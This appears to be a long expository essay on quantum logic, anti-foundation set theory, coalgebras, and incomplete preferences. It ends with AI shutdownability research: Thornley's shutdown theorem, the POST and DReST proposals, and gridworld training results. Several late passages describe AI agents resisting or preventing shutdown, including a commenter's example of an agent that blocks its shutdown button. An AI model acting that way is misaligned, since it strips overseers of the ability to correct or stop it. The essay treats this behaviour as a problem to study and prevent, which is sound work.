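In a 1981 paper, Putnam suggested that two statements can both be true while their conjunction is false, because they belong to different "frames" and cannot both be useful for prediction. Maudlin objects that this is about whether statements are useful for prediction, not whether they are true, and that we can also have an "and" that is true whenever both parts are. By 1994 Putnam had abandoned quantum logic. In *A Philosopher Looks at Quantum Mechanics (Again)* (2005), he surveyed the interpretations of quantum mechanics but left out his own as "unworkable". He also withdrew his earlier reasons for rejecting David Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions and classical logic applies.

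Maudlin concludes that the analogy with geometry was flawed from the start, since geometry describes space, while nothing physical corresponds to "and" and "or". His argument needs a small correction, because the lattice of subspaces does describe something physical, namely how the possible tests on a system are related. But we can describe those relations in classical logic, just as we can describe the inside of Klein's disc in Euclidean geometry.

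### What survived

Judged by the five questions in the introduction, quantum logic did well as algebra but badly as a logic to reason in. The subspaces gave it a model from the start, and its consistency was never in doubt because every classical algebra of propositions is also an orthomodular lattice. Frege's worry about artificial models has little force as long as the propositions are only about tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this operational reading, the failure of the distributive law is unremarkable because it reflects the fact that one cannot carry out all tests together.

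Recovery was only partial. Compatible propositions obey the distributive law, but in an ordinary Hilbert space only the two trivial propositions, one always true and one always false, are compatible with all the others. Bacciagaluppi shows that some more general quantum theories contain further propositions that are compatible with all the others, and for these "a or b" is true only if a is true or b is. The quantum connectives would behave classically for instrument readings if the readings were propositions of this kind, but in our world they presumably are not. Among the main interpretations of standard quantum mechanics, Bacciagaluppi finds that Putnam's revision is tenable only in the many-worlds interpretation, where interference between different outcomes becomes negligible. Even there, quantum logic is only consistent with the solution to the measurement problem, which the interpretation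 itself provides.

The theorems are the most valuable part. In 1957 Andrew Gleason studied the ways of assigning probabilities to closed subspaces so that the whole space gets 1 and the probabilities of perpendicular subspaces add up. He proved that in three or more dimensions, every such assignment comes from a quantum state, or a mixture of states, by the squared-projection rule. So no assignment uses only the values 0 and 1. Because the probabilities vary continuously with direction, such an assignment would give every line the same value. But in three dimensions the values of three perpendicular lines must add up to 1, so they cannot all be 0 or all be 1.

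Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker showed in 1967 that a finite set of directions is enough for the contradiction. In quantum mechanics, therefore, tests cannot all have predetermined answers that are independent of which other tests accompany them. This also rules out the simplest version of Putnam's claim about measurement. Kochen and Specker worked with a different kind of quantum logic, which only allows compatible propositions to be combined. The distributive law never fails in this logic, because the formulas that would violate it are not allowed.

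Other researchers tried to explain why quantum propositions form this particular lattice. In 1963 George Mackey derived much of quantum theory from seven axioms, six of them fairly natural. The seventh, which he admitted was ad hoc, was that the propositions have the structure of the closed subspaces of a Hilbert space. Constantin Piron proved in 1964 that an orthomodular lattice with a few further properties must come from a generalised Hilbert space, though possibly one with exotic numbers as coordinates. One of those properties, the covering law, still has no simple and compelling justification.

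Hardly anyone outside the study of quantum theory uses quantum logic, because reasoning in it means giving up conditional proof and the freedom to carry a premise into each branch of an argument by cases. Mathematicians can study orthomodular lattices without giving up either, because proofs about these lattices are classical.

More recent work often starts from category theory, the general mathematics of structures and the maps between them. In 2004, Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke proposed treating processes and their combination, rather than propositions, as basic. From 1998 on, Chris Isham and Jeremy Butterfield used a branch of category theory called topos theory to collect all the classical views of a quantum system, one for each set of compatible quantities, into a single structure. In this setting, the Kochen–Specker theorem means that one cannot choose a point in every view so that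 all the choices agree. The logic of this structure is intuitionistic, so the distributive law holds but excluded middle fails.

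## The axiom of foundation and sets that contain themselves

Standard set theory (ZFC) avoids the paradoxes of naive set theory by restricting which conditions define a set. It also includes the axiom of foundation, which has little to do with avoiding the paradoxes. This axiom requires every non-empty set x to have a member that shares no member with x.

It follows that no set is a member of itself. If x were a member of x, the set {x} would violate the axiom, because its only member, x, would share the member x with it. The axiom also rules out endless descending chains of membership, x₀ ∋ x₁ ∋ x₂ ∋ …, because each member xₙ of the set {x₀, x₁, x₂, …} would share the member xₙ₊₁ with that set.

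In the usual picture behind the axiom of foundation, we start with nothing and repeatedly form all sets of the things we already have, so every set appears later than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) calls foundation an "optional extra" because it plays no role in formalising mathematics. It also does not prevent Russell's paradox, since adding an axiom cannot remove a contradiction.

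### Every graph as a set

Deleting foundation leaves many questions open, including whether two sets that each contain only themselves must be identical. Suppose x = {x} and y = {y}. Sets are identical if they have the same members, but x and y have the same members only if x = y, so the remaining axioms don't settle the question. It also matters which versions of the remaining axioms are used. *The foundation axiom and elementary self-embeddings of the universe* (Daghighi, Golshani and colleagues, 2013) points out that replacement and collection, two versions of another ZFC axiom, are equivalent with foundation but not without it.

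The British logician Peter Aczel replaced the axiom of foundation with an axiom about graphs, which here are nodes connected by arrows. A node's children are the nodes its arrows point to. A decoration of a graph assigns each node a set whose members are exactly the sets assigned to that node's children. For example, a graph might have three nodes, with arrows from the top node to the other two and from the middle node to the bottom one. The bottom node has no children, so its set is ∅. The middle node's set is then {∅}, and the top node's is {∅, {∅}}.

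Under foundation, a graph has a decoration only if no path of arrows goes on forever. Under Aczel's anti-foundation axiom (AFA), every graph has exactly one decoration. Forti and Honsell had already studied an equivalent axiom in *Set theory with free construction principles* (1983), but AFA became widely known through Aczel's book *Non-Well-Founded Sets* (1988).

A single node with an arrow to itself now stands for a set Ω with Ω = {Ω}. Since the decoration is unique, there is only one such set. The equations x = {y} and y = {x} have a graph with two nodes, each with an arrow to the other. Assigning Ω to both nodes gives a decoration, because Ω = {Ω}. This is the only decoration, so x and y are both Ω.

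Under AFA, two nodes stand for the same set exactly when some bisimulation relates them. A relation between nodes is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates a to b, every child of a is related to some child of b, and every child of b has some child of a related to it. In the graph for x and y, the relation that relates every node to every node is a bisimulation, so x = y. The set z = {∅, z} also contains itself, but it is not Ω. A bisimulation relating z to Ω would have to relate the node for ∅ to the only child of Ω, which is Ω itself. This is impossible because the node for ∅ has no children and Ω has one.

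### Consistency and recovery

Aczel's consistency proof uses graphs as sets, much as the disc model uses chords as lines. Ackerman (2007) goes through the proof step by step in *Lecture Notes on Aczel's Antifoundation Axiom at Logic Seminar (Fall 2007)*. The proof works in ZFC and starts with all graphs that have one marked node from which one can reach every other node. Two graphs count as equal if a bisimulation relates their marked nodes. A graph's members are the graphs obtained by moving its mark to a child of the marked node. The graph with a single looped node is therefore a member of itself in this sense, although it is an ordinary object of ZFC, where no set contains itself.

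One then checks that these graphs satisfy the axioms. One collects several graphs into a set by putting them side by side and adding a new marked node with an arrow to each of their marked nodes. One decorates a graph G by assigning to each node the graph G with the mark moved to that node. The decoration is unique because graphs related by a bisimulation count as equal. A contradiction in the new theory would thus be a contradiction about graphs in ZFC.

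Ordinary set theory can be fully recovered after foundation is given up. The sets without endless descending membership chains form a universe within the larger one, and it satisfies foundation and the rest of ZFC. Daghighi and colleagues note that the new theory proves a statement about these ordinary sets exactly if ZFC proves it. However, a method of proof is lost. With foundation, one can prove that all sets have a property by showing that every set has it whenever its members do. This inference fails for Ω, whose only member is Ω, so one has to argue with bisimulations instead.

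### Rival replacements

AFA is one of several ways to replace foundation. Paul Finsler proposed in 1926 that two sets are identical if their graphs have the same shape, and that otherwise there should be as many sets as possible. In 1960 Dana Scott instead compared the trees made by following a graph's arrows and drawing a new node at every step. Maurice Boffa required only that sets with the same members be identical. The equation x = {x} has more solutions in Boffa's universe than any set can hold, but exactly one in each of the other three.

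Some small systems of equations separate all four. The table shows whether each has a solution in which different letters stand for different sets.

| Equations | Aczel | Scott | Finsler | Boffa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = {a, b}, b = {b} | no | yes | yes | yes |
| p = {p, q}, q = {p, r}, r = {p, s}, s = {q, r} | no | no | yes | yes |
| x = {y}, y = {x} | no | no | no | yes |

Every letter in the middle row has two members, so all four unfold into the same infinite branching tree and must be the same set under Scott's axiom. They can be different sets under Finsler's axiom, because no symmetry of the graph maps one letter to another.

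All four axioms are consistent if ZFC is, and so is an infinite family of others that Ju (2026) constructs in *A new kind of anti-foundation axioms*. One of them agrees with Finsler's except that it forbids any set whose graph contains three looped nodes in a row. It therefore allows a and b from the table to differ, but does not allow a further set c = {c, a}. Ju needed these axioms to show that Aczel's method of generating alternatives misses some, but the ban on three loops is too arbitrary to be persuasive as a view about sets.

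Philosophers disagree about which of the four axioms is right. Adam Rieger defends Finsler's because it gives the richest universe in which a set's structure determines its identity. Luca Incurvati defends AFA by arguing that two sets depicted by the same graph must be identical. Ju and Jing (2024) object in *Comparing Anti-foundation Axioms by Comparing Identity Conditions for Sets* that the proper analogue of having the same members is being depicted by all the same graphs. Only AFA satisfies this weaker condition, but the condition does not imply AFA. I doubt that the idea of a set is definite enough to determine which axiom is right. AFA has become the most used of the four because of what people wanted to model with it.

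### Streams, processes and the liar

A stream of numbers is a pair consisting of a number and another stream. The stream s = ⟨0, s⟩, for example, is an endless run of zeros. Set theorists usually define the pair ⟨a, b⟩ as {{a}, {a, b}}, so s would be a member of {0, s}, which is a member of s. The axiom of foundation therefore rules out streams in this literal sense, but the anti-foundation axiom (AFA) allows them, and one can define them by equations.

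Aczel ran into the same obstacle with processes. He was working on Robin Milner's calculus of communicating systems, a language for describing concurrent programs, and wanted to treat a process as the set of its possible next steps. Each step is a pair of an action and the process that follows. A clock that ticks forever is then C = {⟨tick, C⟩}. A clock that alternates between two internal states, D = {⟨tick, E⟩} and E = {⟨tick, D⟩}, is the same set under AFA. This is sensible because an outside observer could not tell the two clocks apart.

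Bisimulation can also distinguish processes that can perform the same sequences of actions. Suppose one vending machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another selects one of the drinks as it takes the coin. Both can produce "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but only the first guarantees tea to a customer who wants it. No bisimulation relates them, because after the coin the first machine offers both drinks and the second offers only one.

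Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy applied AFA to the liar paradox in *The Liar* (1987). They modelled a proposition as an object made up of its constituents, so a proposition about itself is one of its own constituents. AFA allows such an object but does not resolve the paradox. To resolve it, they added that a proposition concerns only a limited part of the world, and that the liar's falsity lies outside the part it concerns. Barwise and Lawrence Moss covered many such applications in their textbook *Vicious Circles* (1996).

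These examples are all coalgebras. A coalgebra is a collection of states with a function that gives, for each state, what one can observe there and what comes next. The equations x = ⟨0, y⟩ and y = ⟨1, x⟩ are a coalgebra with two states. A coalgebra is final if every coalgebra of the same kind has exactly one map into it that preserves the observations and the next states. For streams, the infinite sequences of numbers form a final coalgebra, and the unique map sends x to 0, 1, 0, 1, … . A graph is also a coalgebra, in which each node is followed by a set of nodes. AFA amounts to the claim that the universe of sets is the final coalgebra for graphs.

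### Types that include beliefs about types

Players in a game often lack information about the world and each other. Suppose Ann and Bob are bidding for a mine that may be rich or poor. Ann's best bid depends on how likely she thinks the mine is to be rich, and on Bob's bid. Bob's bid depends in turn on what he thinks about the mine, what he thinks Ann thinks, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1967 that this apparent "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" had held back the theory of such games. He solved this by giving each player a type, which determines the player's beliefs about the world and about the other player's type.

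Suppose the mine is equally likely to be rich or poor, and Ann and Bob each commission a separate survey that is right 80% of the time. Ann is of type a₁ if her survey is favourable and a₂ if it is not, and Bob is of type b₁ or b₂. Ann's types then have these beliefs:

| | rich, b₁ | rich, b₂ | poor, b₁ | poor, b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 64% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| a₂ | 16% | 4% | 16% | 64% |

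Bob's table is the same with the roles exchanged. If Ann is of type a₁, she thinks the mine has an 80% chance of being rich. She also thinks there is a 68% chance that Bob is of type b₁, who gives the mine the same 80%, and a 32% chance that he is of type b₂, who gives it 20%. So she expects Bob's probability to be 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20%, or about 61%. The same calculation one level up shows that she expects Bob to expect her probability to be about 54%. These expectations continue through infinitely many levels, approaching 50%, and the two tables determine all of them.

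The definition is circular, because a₁ is a belief about b₁ and b₂, which are beliefs about a₁ and a₂. If a type were literally its row in the table, the axiom of foundation would forbid it. But game theorists treat a₁ as a label and add a function from labels to probability distributions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universal Harsanyi type spaces* explains. The labels and the function together form a coalgebra, which foundation allows.

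An analyst who allows only two types per player excludes any belief Ann might hold that neither of her types has. Meier (2006) points out in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* that a fixed type space can be restrictive for this reason. Game theorists therefore looked for a universal type space, which contains every possible type exactly once.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space in 1985 by building up beliefs level by level. A player's first-level belief is a distribution over states of the world, the second-level belief is a distribution over states and the other player's first-level beliefs, and so on. The levels must agree, so if Ann gives the state "rich" a probability of 80% at the first level, she must do so at every later level. Under suitable topological assumptions, each complete sequence of levels determines a distribution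 over states of the world and the other player's sequences, so the sequences can serve as types. Economists still use constructions of this kind, for instance in *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025).

Without topological assumptions, the limit of the levels may not be a universal space. In 1998 Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet constructed one by describing each type in every type space by the sentences true of it, such as "Ann thinks it at least 60% likely that Bob thinks it at least 70% likely that the mine is rich", and using the complete descriptions as the new space's types. Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo recognised the result as a final coalgebra. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional related modeling of circularity*, in 2006 they generalised the construction to every kind of coalgebra that can be described using fixed spaces, products, disjoint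 unions and probability distributions. But Meier proved that no universal space exists if probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events and every subset of a type space counts as an event.

### Whether the axiom was needed

Mertens and Zamir worked in ordinary set theory, three years before Aczel's book, so the application nearest to agency did not depend on AFA. There is also a general reason to think that other applications do not need it. The axiom of choice still holds in Aczel's universe, and it implies that one can match the members of any set one-to-one with those of an ordinary set. Any structure made of self-containing sets therefore has an exact copy made of ordinary ones, so giving up foundation cannot create a type space or a system of processes with a new structure.

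One can even have streams that literally are pairs of a number and a stream without giving up foundation. Thomas Forster and Lawrence Paulson pointed out in the 1990s that it is enough to change the definition of a pair. Let the new pair of a and b consist of all ⟨0, u⟩ with u in a and all ⟨1, v⟩ with v in b, where the angle brackets are the old pairs. Now take the infinite set

s = {⟨0, 0⟩, ⟨1, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩, ⟨1, ⟨1, ⟨0, 0⟩⟩⟩, …}

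Set theorists define the number 1 as {0}, so the new pair of 1 and s consists of ⟨0, 0⟩ and every pair ⟨1, x⟩ with x in s. This set is s itself, so s is an endless stream of ones, and it is also an ordinary set. Paulson's practical reason for preferring this method was that he wanted to use an existing theorem prover without changing its set theory.

The trick does not work for x = {x}, and the Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people who use coalgebras constantly may still find AFA convenient, though this is a modest defence. Rutten and Turi show in *On the Foundations of Final Semantics* that final coalgebras for the semantics of programming languages also exist among metric spaces and partial orders, where no set needs to contain itself.

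I think the objection is right about the axiom, but it is less clear that the tools would have spread as they did without it. Bisimulation probably would have, since *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) finds that researchers in computer science, modal logic and set theory discovered it independently at about the same time. Coalgebra is more closely connected to AFA. Aczel used it to organise his theory of sets, and computer scientists who read his book for its treatment of processes went on to study coalgebras in their own right.

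## Completeness and preferences with gaps

The completeness axiom says that an agent can compare any two lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded that one might doubt it, and in 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Real people violate the other axioms too, but Aumann could accept those as ideals. He did not see why a rational agent must have a view on every pair of options, when some are very complicated and others will never be on offer. Somebody who cannot say whether life as a surgeon would be better or worse than life as a musician has not obviously made a mistake. Such a person has a preference gap, meaning that they neither prefer one life to the other nor find the two equally good.

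### Many utility functions instead of one

Suppose somebody looking for a flat cares about light and quiet, measured by the utility functions u₁ and u₂ respectively. Flat A is bright and noisy, with scores of (4, 1), and flat B is dark and quiet, with scores of (1, 4). Flat A⁺ is flat A after a renovation that made it brighter and quieter, with scores of (5, 2). This person prefers one flat to another if and only if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on one. So they prefer A⁺ to A, but have no preference between A and B, or between A⁺ and B.

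Aumann showed that, with finitely many outcomes and suitable versions of the other axioms, a single utility function can agree with every preference such an agent has. Here the sum of the two scores does so, giving A⁺ 7 points and A 5. But a single function cannot show where the gaps are. The sum also gives B 5 points, so it wrongly ranks A and B as equally good and A⁺ as better than B.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of utility functions. They proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

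Y ≼ X if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U

where EUᵤ is the expected utility calculated with u. (They also have to assume that every lottery is at least as good as itself, which used to follow from completeness.) In the example, U contains u₁ and u₂. Adding weighted averages of the two changes nothing, because an inequality that holds for both functions also holds for every average of them. If U contains only one function, there are no gaps, and we are back at expected utility theory.

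One can think of U as a committee that acts only when it is unanimous. Nishimura and Ok point out that the preferences of an actual committee or family may well be incomplete because its members disagree.

The continuity axiom also needed rewording. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's system, if A ≼ B ≼ C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose there is a worst lottery and a best one. Every lottery is then exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and by independence the agent can compare all such gambles, so completeness would follow from the other axioms. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assume instead that if X is at least as good as Y for every pair (X, Y) in a convergent sequence, the same holds for the limiting pair.

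### How a gap differs from indifference

Someone who watches a single choice between A and B cannot distinguish a gap from indifference, because the person may toss a coin in both cases. The difference appears when A is replaced by A⁺, a slightly better version that philosophers call a sweetening of A. If the person found A and B equally good, they would prefer A⁺ to B by transitivity. If they do not, they have a gap between A and B rather than indifference. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that this argument from sweetening is one of three closely related arguments, and works out exactly which assumptions about rationality each of them needs.

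The test is simple for two flats but not for a large body of data. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) studies the case where researchers cannot choose which menus of options people face. In that case, checking whether the observed choices fit some incomplete preference is computationally hard, though the same check is not hard for complete preferences.

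A theory that allows gaps must also specify how an agent chooses between options it doesn't rank. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed an inertia rule, under which an agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Someone who doesn't rank flats A and B, for example, stays in whichever one they already live in. People often behave like this, asking more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Choices without preferences* (2025) explains this effect and several other supposed anomalies as rational responses to incomplete preferences.

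### The money pump and the dispute about coherence

Suppose the person lives in A⁺ and a landlord offers to swap it for B. They have no preference between the two, so they may accept. The landlord then offers A in return for B, and again they may accept. If they accept both offers, they end up in A, which is worse than A⁺ in both respects, even though they knew about both offers in advance.

Unlike the academic in Gustafsson's example, this person could have refused either offer without acting against a preference. Bewley's inertia rule prevents the loss, because someone who follows it never leaves A⁺. But the rule would also make someone who starts in A refuse B, even if they knew that they could later swap B for A⁺, which they prefer to A.

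Gustafsson thinks the pump can be made compelling. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he relies on principles of precaution. Roughly, it is irrational to go on to a later choice that might leave one worse off than stopping would and cannot leave one better off. The obvious reply is that an agent who controls the later choice can choose the harmless option when it comes. More recently, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) concede in a footnote to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones.

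The question matters to people concerned with AI alignment because many of them had relied on what they called coherence theorems. These theorems supposedly show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, where a dominated strategy is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The argument is that an advanced AI would avoid such strategies and will therefore maximise expected utility.

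In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that there are no such theorems. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker exploits someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, do not constrain preferences. The complete class theorem of statistics connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes completeness. That leaves money pumps, which are arguments with disputable premises. Thornley added that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness.

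Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, responded by sketching a theorem of the missing kind. He wrote that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent has no grounds to object. He combined this argument with the complete class theorem and the usual money pump against cyclic preferences.

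But Thornley had already described an agent that does object. Its policy is never to choose anything worse than an option it turned down earlier, so if it has given up A⁺ for B, it refuses A. This never requires it to act against its preferences. Suppose it turned down Z, and the policy now forbids X because X is worse than Z. If the only other option were Y, and the agent preferred X to Y, then Y would also be worse than Z by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept Z.

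Yudkowsky's argument fails against such an agent because the argument assumes that the agent ignores what it has given up. The agent does violate Gustafsson's premise that only the options still open matter, but it departs less from this premise than a resolute agent does. A resolute agent may have to act against its current preferences, while this agent lets the past decide only where it has no preference. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also concludes that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, using the example of someone who cannot compare a diving holiday with a safari.

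### Petersen's choice rule

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a general rule of this kind and proves what it achieves. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which a different Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices. The agent first rules out every option that is worse than another available one. It then rules out any option it finds exactly as good as one already ruled out, and may choose any of the rest.

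Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point the agent may choose any available plan that Strong Maximality allows and that was not strictly dominated earlier. In the example with the flats, the person starts with three plans: stay in A⁺, move to B and stay there, or move to B and then to A. The plan that ends in A is worse than staying in A⁺, so they will not start on it. If they move to B, Strong Maximality by itself would allow them to move on to A, since they have no preference between A and B. But the dynamic rule excludes this because the plan that ends in A was dominated at the start.

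The proofs assume something weaker than transitivity, namely that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it finds each option at least as good as the one before and strictly prefers at least one. Petersen shows that, when outcomes are certain, no sequence of offers can force such an agent into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead. If it does look ahead and follows the dynamic rule, it also avoids unforced sure losses and never passes up a sure gain. Under uncertainty, this holds for agents that make a new plan at every step, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For agents that reason backwards from the last choice, it holds without that condition. Bradley's original rule does not give agents that reason backwards this protection, even under certainty.

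In a later article in *Theory and Decision*, Petersen characterises the most permissive rule, based only on preferences, that keeps an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences consistent over time. The result determines how much freedom such an agent can keep, whereas earlier arguments were about whether it could avoid loss at all.

### Do the gaps close?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work in agent foundations, argued in 2023 that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to remove them. Such an agent can be modelled as a committee of two members, each with a veto, one of whom cares about light and the other about quiet. Their current flat scores 3 for light and 3 for quiet, or (3, 3). Next year they will be offered either an (8, 2) flat or a (2, 8) flat, with equal probability. If each member is free to use the veto then, one of them will block whichever offer arrives,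 and they will stay at (3, 3). If they agree in advance to accept either offer, their expected scores are (5, 5), which both prefer. A committee that accepts either offer acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two scores, and therefore as if it had no gaps.

Petersen's rule also excludes refusing both offers. Accepting only the bright flat gives expected scores of (5.5, 2.5), and accepting only the quiet one gives (2.5, 5.5). Neither is worse than accepting both, so in this example an agent with foresight rules out one of the four plans and can choose any of the other three.

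Wentworth and Lorell are still partly right. Each of the three plans is best under some weighted average of the scores. Accepting both offers is best if the weight on light is between 1/6 and 5/6, and accepting only the bright flat is best if it is above 5/6. In general, if an agent can also randomise between plans, every undominated plan maximises some weighted average. So an observer who sees only what the agent does can describe it as an expected utility maximiser, though nobody could have predicted which one.

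Petersen calls the worry that gaps close in this way the trammelling concern, and replies that it rests on confusing what an agent may do with what it does. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water that is equally far away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but its preferences have not changed, and it could just as well have set out for the water.

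That reply works only if the agent foresaw its choices. If options turn up that it had never thought of, its earlier decisions may restrict it in ways it did not plan. Petersen proves limits on this effect for cases without chance events. Gaps close only if new options appear, and the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another sets an upper bound on how much can close, however many choices the agent faces.

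The reply is less reassuring if the gap is supposed to make an AI safe. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* imagines an agent with a gap between its shutdown button being pressed and not being pressed. The agent picks a plan for one of the two outcomes and from then on acts as if it preferred that outcome. If it picks the plan in which nobody presses the button, it will actively prevent anyone from pressing it, even though it could equally well have picked the other plan.

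### Gambles between options that the agent cannot compare

Let B⁺ be flat B after a renovation, with scores of (2, 5), and consider two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unrenovated | A | B |
| Renovated | B⁺ | A⁺ |

According to stochastic dominance, an agent should prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes. The second gamble does this, since it offers a renovated version of each flat with the same probability. But if the coin lands heads, the agent does not prefer B⁺ to A, and if it lands tails, it does not prefer A⁺ to B. Some philosophers conclude that the agent need not prefer the second gamble, since it knows it won't prefer that gamble's outcome. They accept statewise maximality, under which a gamble is permissible if its outcome is certain not to be worse than that of the alternative.

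Francis and Gustafsson argue that this is a mistake if gaps are permissible, though they doubt that gaps are. They need only show that the agent should be indifferent between getting A on heads and B on tails, and getting B on heads and A on tails. The second gamble is better than the reversed version of the first whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the first.

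They prove this by introducing a third outcome that is worse than both in every respect, for example a damp cellar. There is no difficulty in comparing the cellar with A, so an agent should not care which side of a coin goes with which. The same is true of the cellar and B. Now take three equally likely events, and write down what the agent gets in each:

A, B, cellar
cellar, B, A
B, cellar, A
B, A, cellar

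Each line comes from the one above by swapping the cellar with one of the flats. By the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore the event in which nothing changes, so it should be indifferent between neighbouring lines. By transitivity, it is indifferent between the first line and the last, which differ only in that A and B are swapped.

The theory of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gives the same ranking as stochastic dominance here. The expected scores are (2.5, 2.5) for the first gamble and (3.5, 3.5) for the second, so the second ranks higher on both utility functions. The conflict therefore comes from the assumption that a gap between the possible outcomes implies a gap between the gambles, not from gaps themselves.

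Francis and Gustafsson also reject negative dominance, for much the same reason. Under this principle, an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. They imagine a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble yields $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the first job is better in both respects. Someone may sensibly prefer that job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

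### Agents without preferences about when they shut down

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the shutdown problem, the problem of building an AI agent that pursues goals competently but lets people switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. Under several assumptions, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button will try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from continuing to run, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects from stopping. An agent that finds the two prospects exactly equal would leave the button alone, but a slight improvement in either would make the agent prefer that one. An agent with a gap between the two prospects can still lack a preference after such an improvement.

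The theorem assumes complete preferences, so Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have gaps in their preferences. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. They call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random, not necessarily with equal probabilities.

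Such an agent chooses a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Outside training, though, actions rarely fix the time of shutdown and usually only change its probability, so choosing between lengths at random need not mean deciding at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under some further conditions, an agent that satisfies POST will be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. They compare an agent that isn't neutral to a person who willingly lets a coin decide and then pays to bias the coin. If resisting shutdown always requires giving something up, a neutral agent will not resist.

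Thornley and colleagues use negative dominance, one of these further conditions, to show that the agent has no preference between two lotteries that have no possible length in common. They think advanced agents will probably satisfy it because it seems necessary for pursuing goals effectively, but the job example is good evidence that it isn't necessary. The proposal could still work without negative dominance, since they also suggest training agents directly to have no preferences between such lotteries. But the step from simple choices to uncertain ones would then depend more on training and less on proof.

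### The DReST reward

Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), to produce these gaps. They tested it in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. The game ends after a fixed number of moves, but the agent can delay the end by stepping on a button.

1. The agent plays many rounds in the same gridworld. It cannot observe or remember what it did in earlier rounds.
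2. When it collects a coin of value c, the program divides c by m, the largest total value it could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. A perfect short round therefore earns as much as a perfect long one.
3. The program multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how often the agent has chosen that length before.

The full formula is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m)

where i is the number of the current round, a is how many earlier rounds had the chosen length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in each of the first nine rounds. In round ten, another long trajectory multiplies its reward by about 0.62, and a short one multiplies it by about 1.61.

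The agent would alternate between the lengths if it could count rounds. Since it can't, the best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward does this, as long as there is more than one round.

They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two with equal probability. Usefulness is the share of coin value the agent collects out of the total available at the length it chose. In their main example, they trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 rounds each. The ordinary agents scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, while the DReST agents scored 0.99 and 0.90.

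The value of m may be unknown for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues therefore repeated the training without dividing by m, and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m may be good enough.

### Larger agents and language models

The first agents stored a separate choice for every situation in a single gridworld, so they could not generalise to new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. On the test gridworlds, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C.

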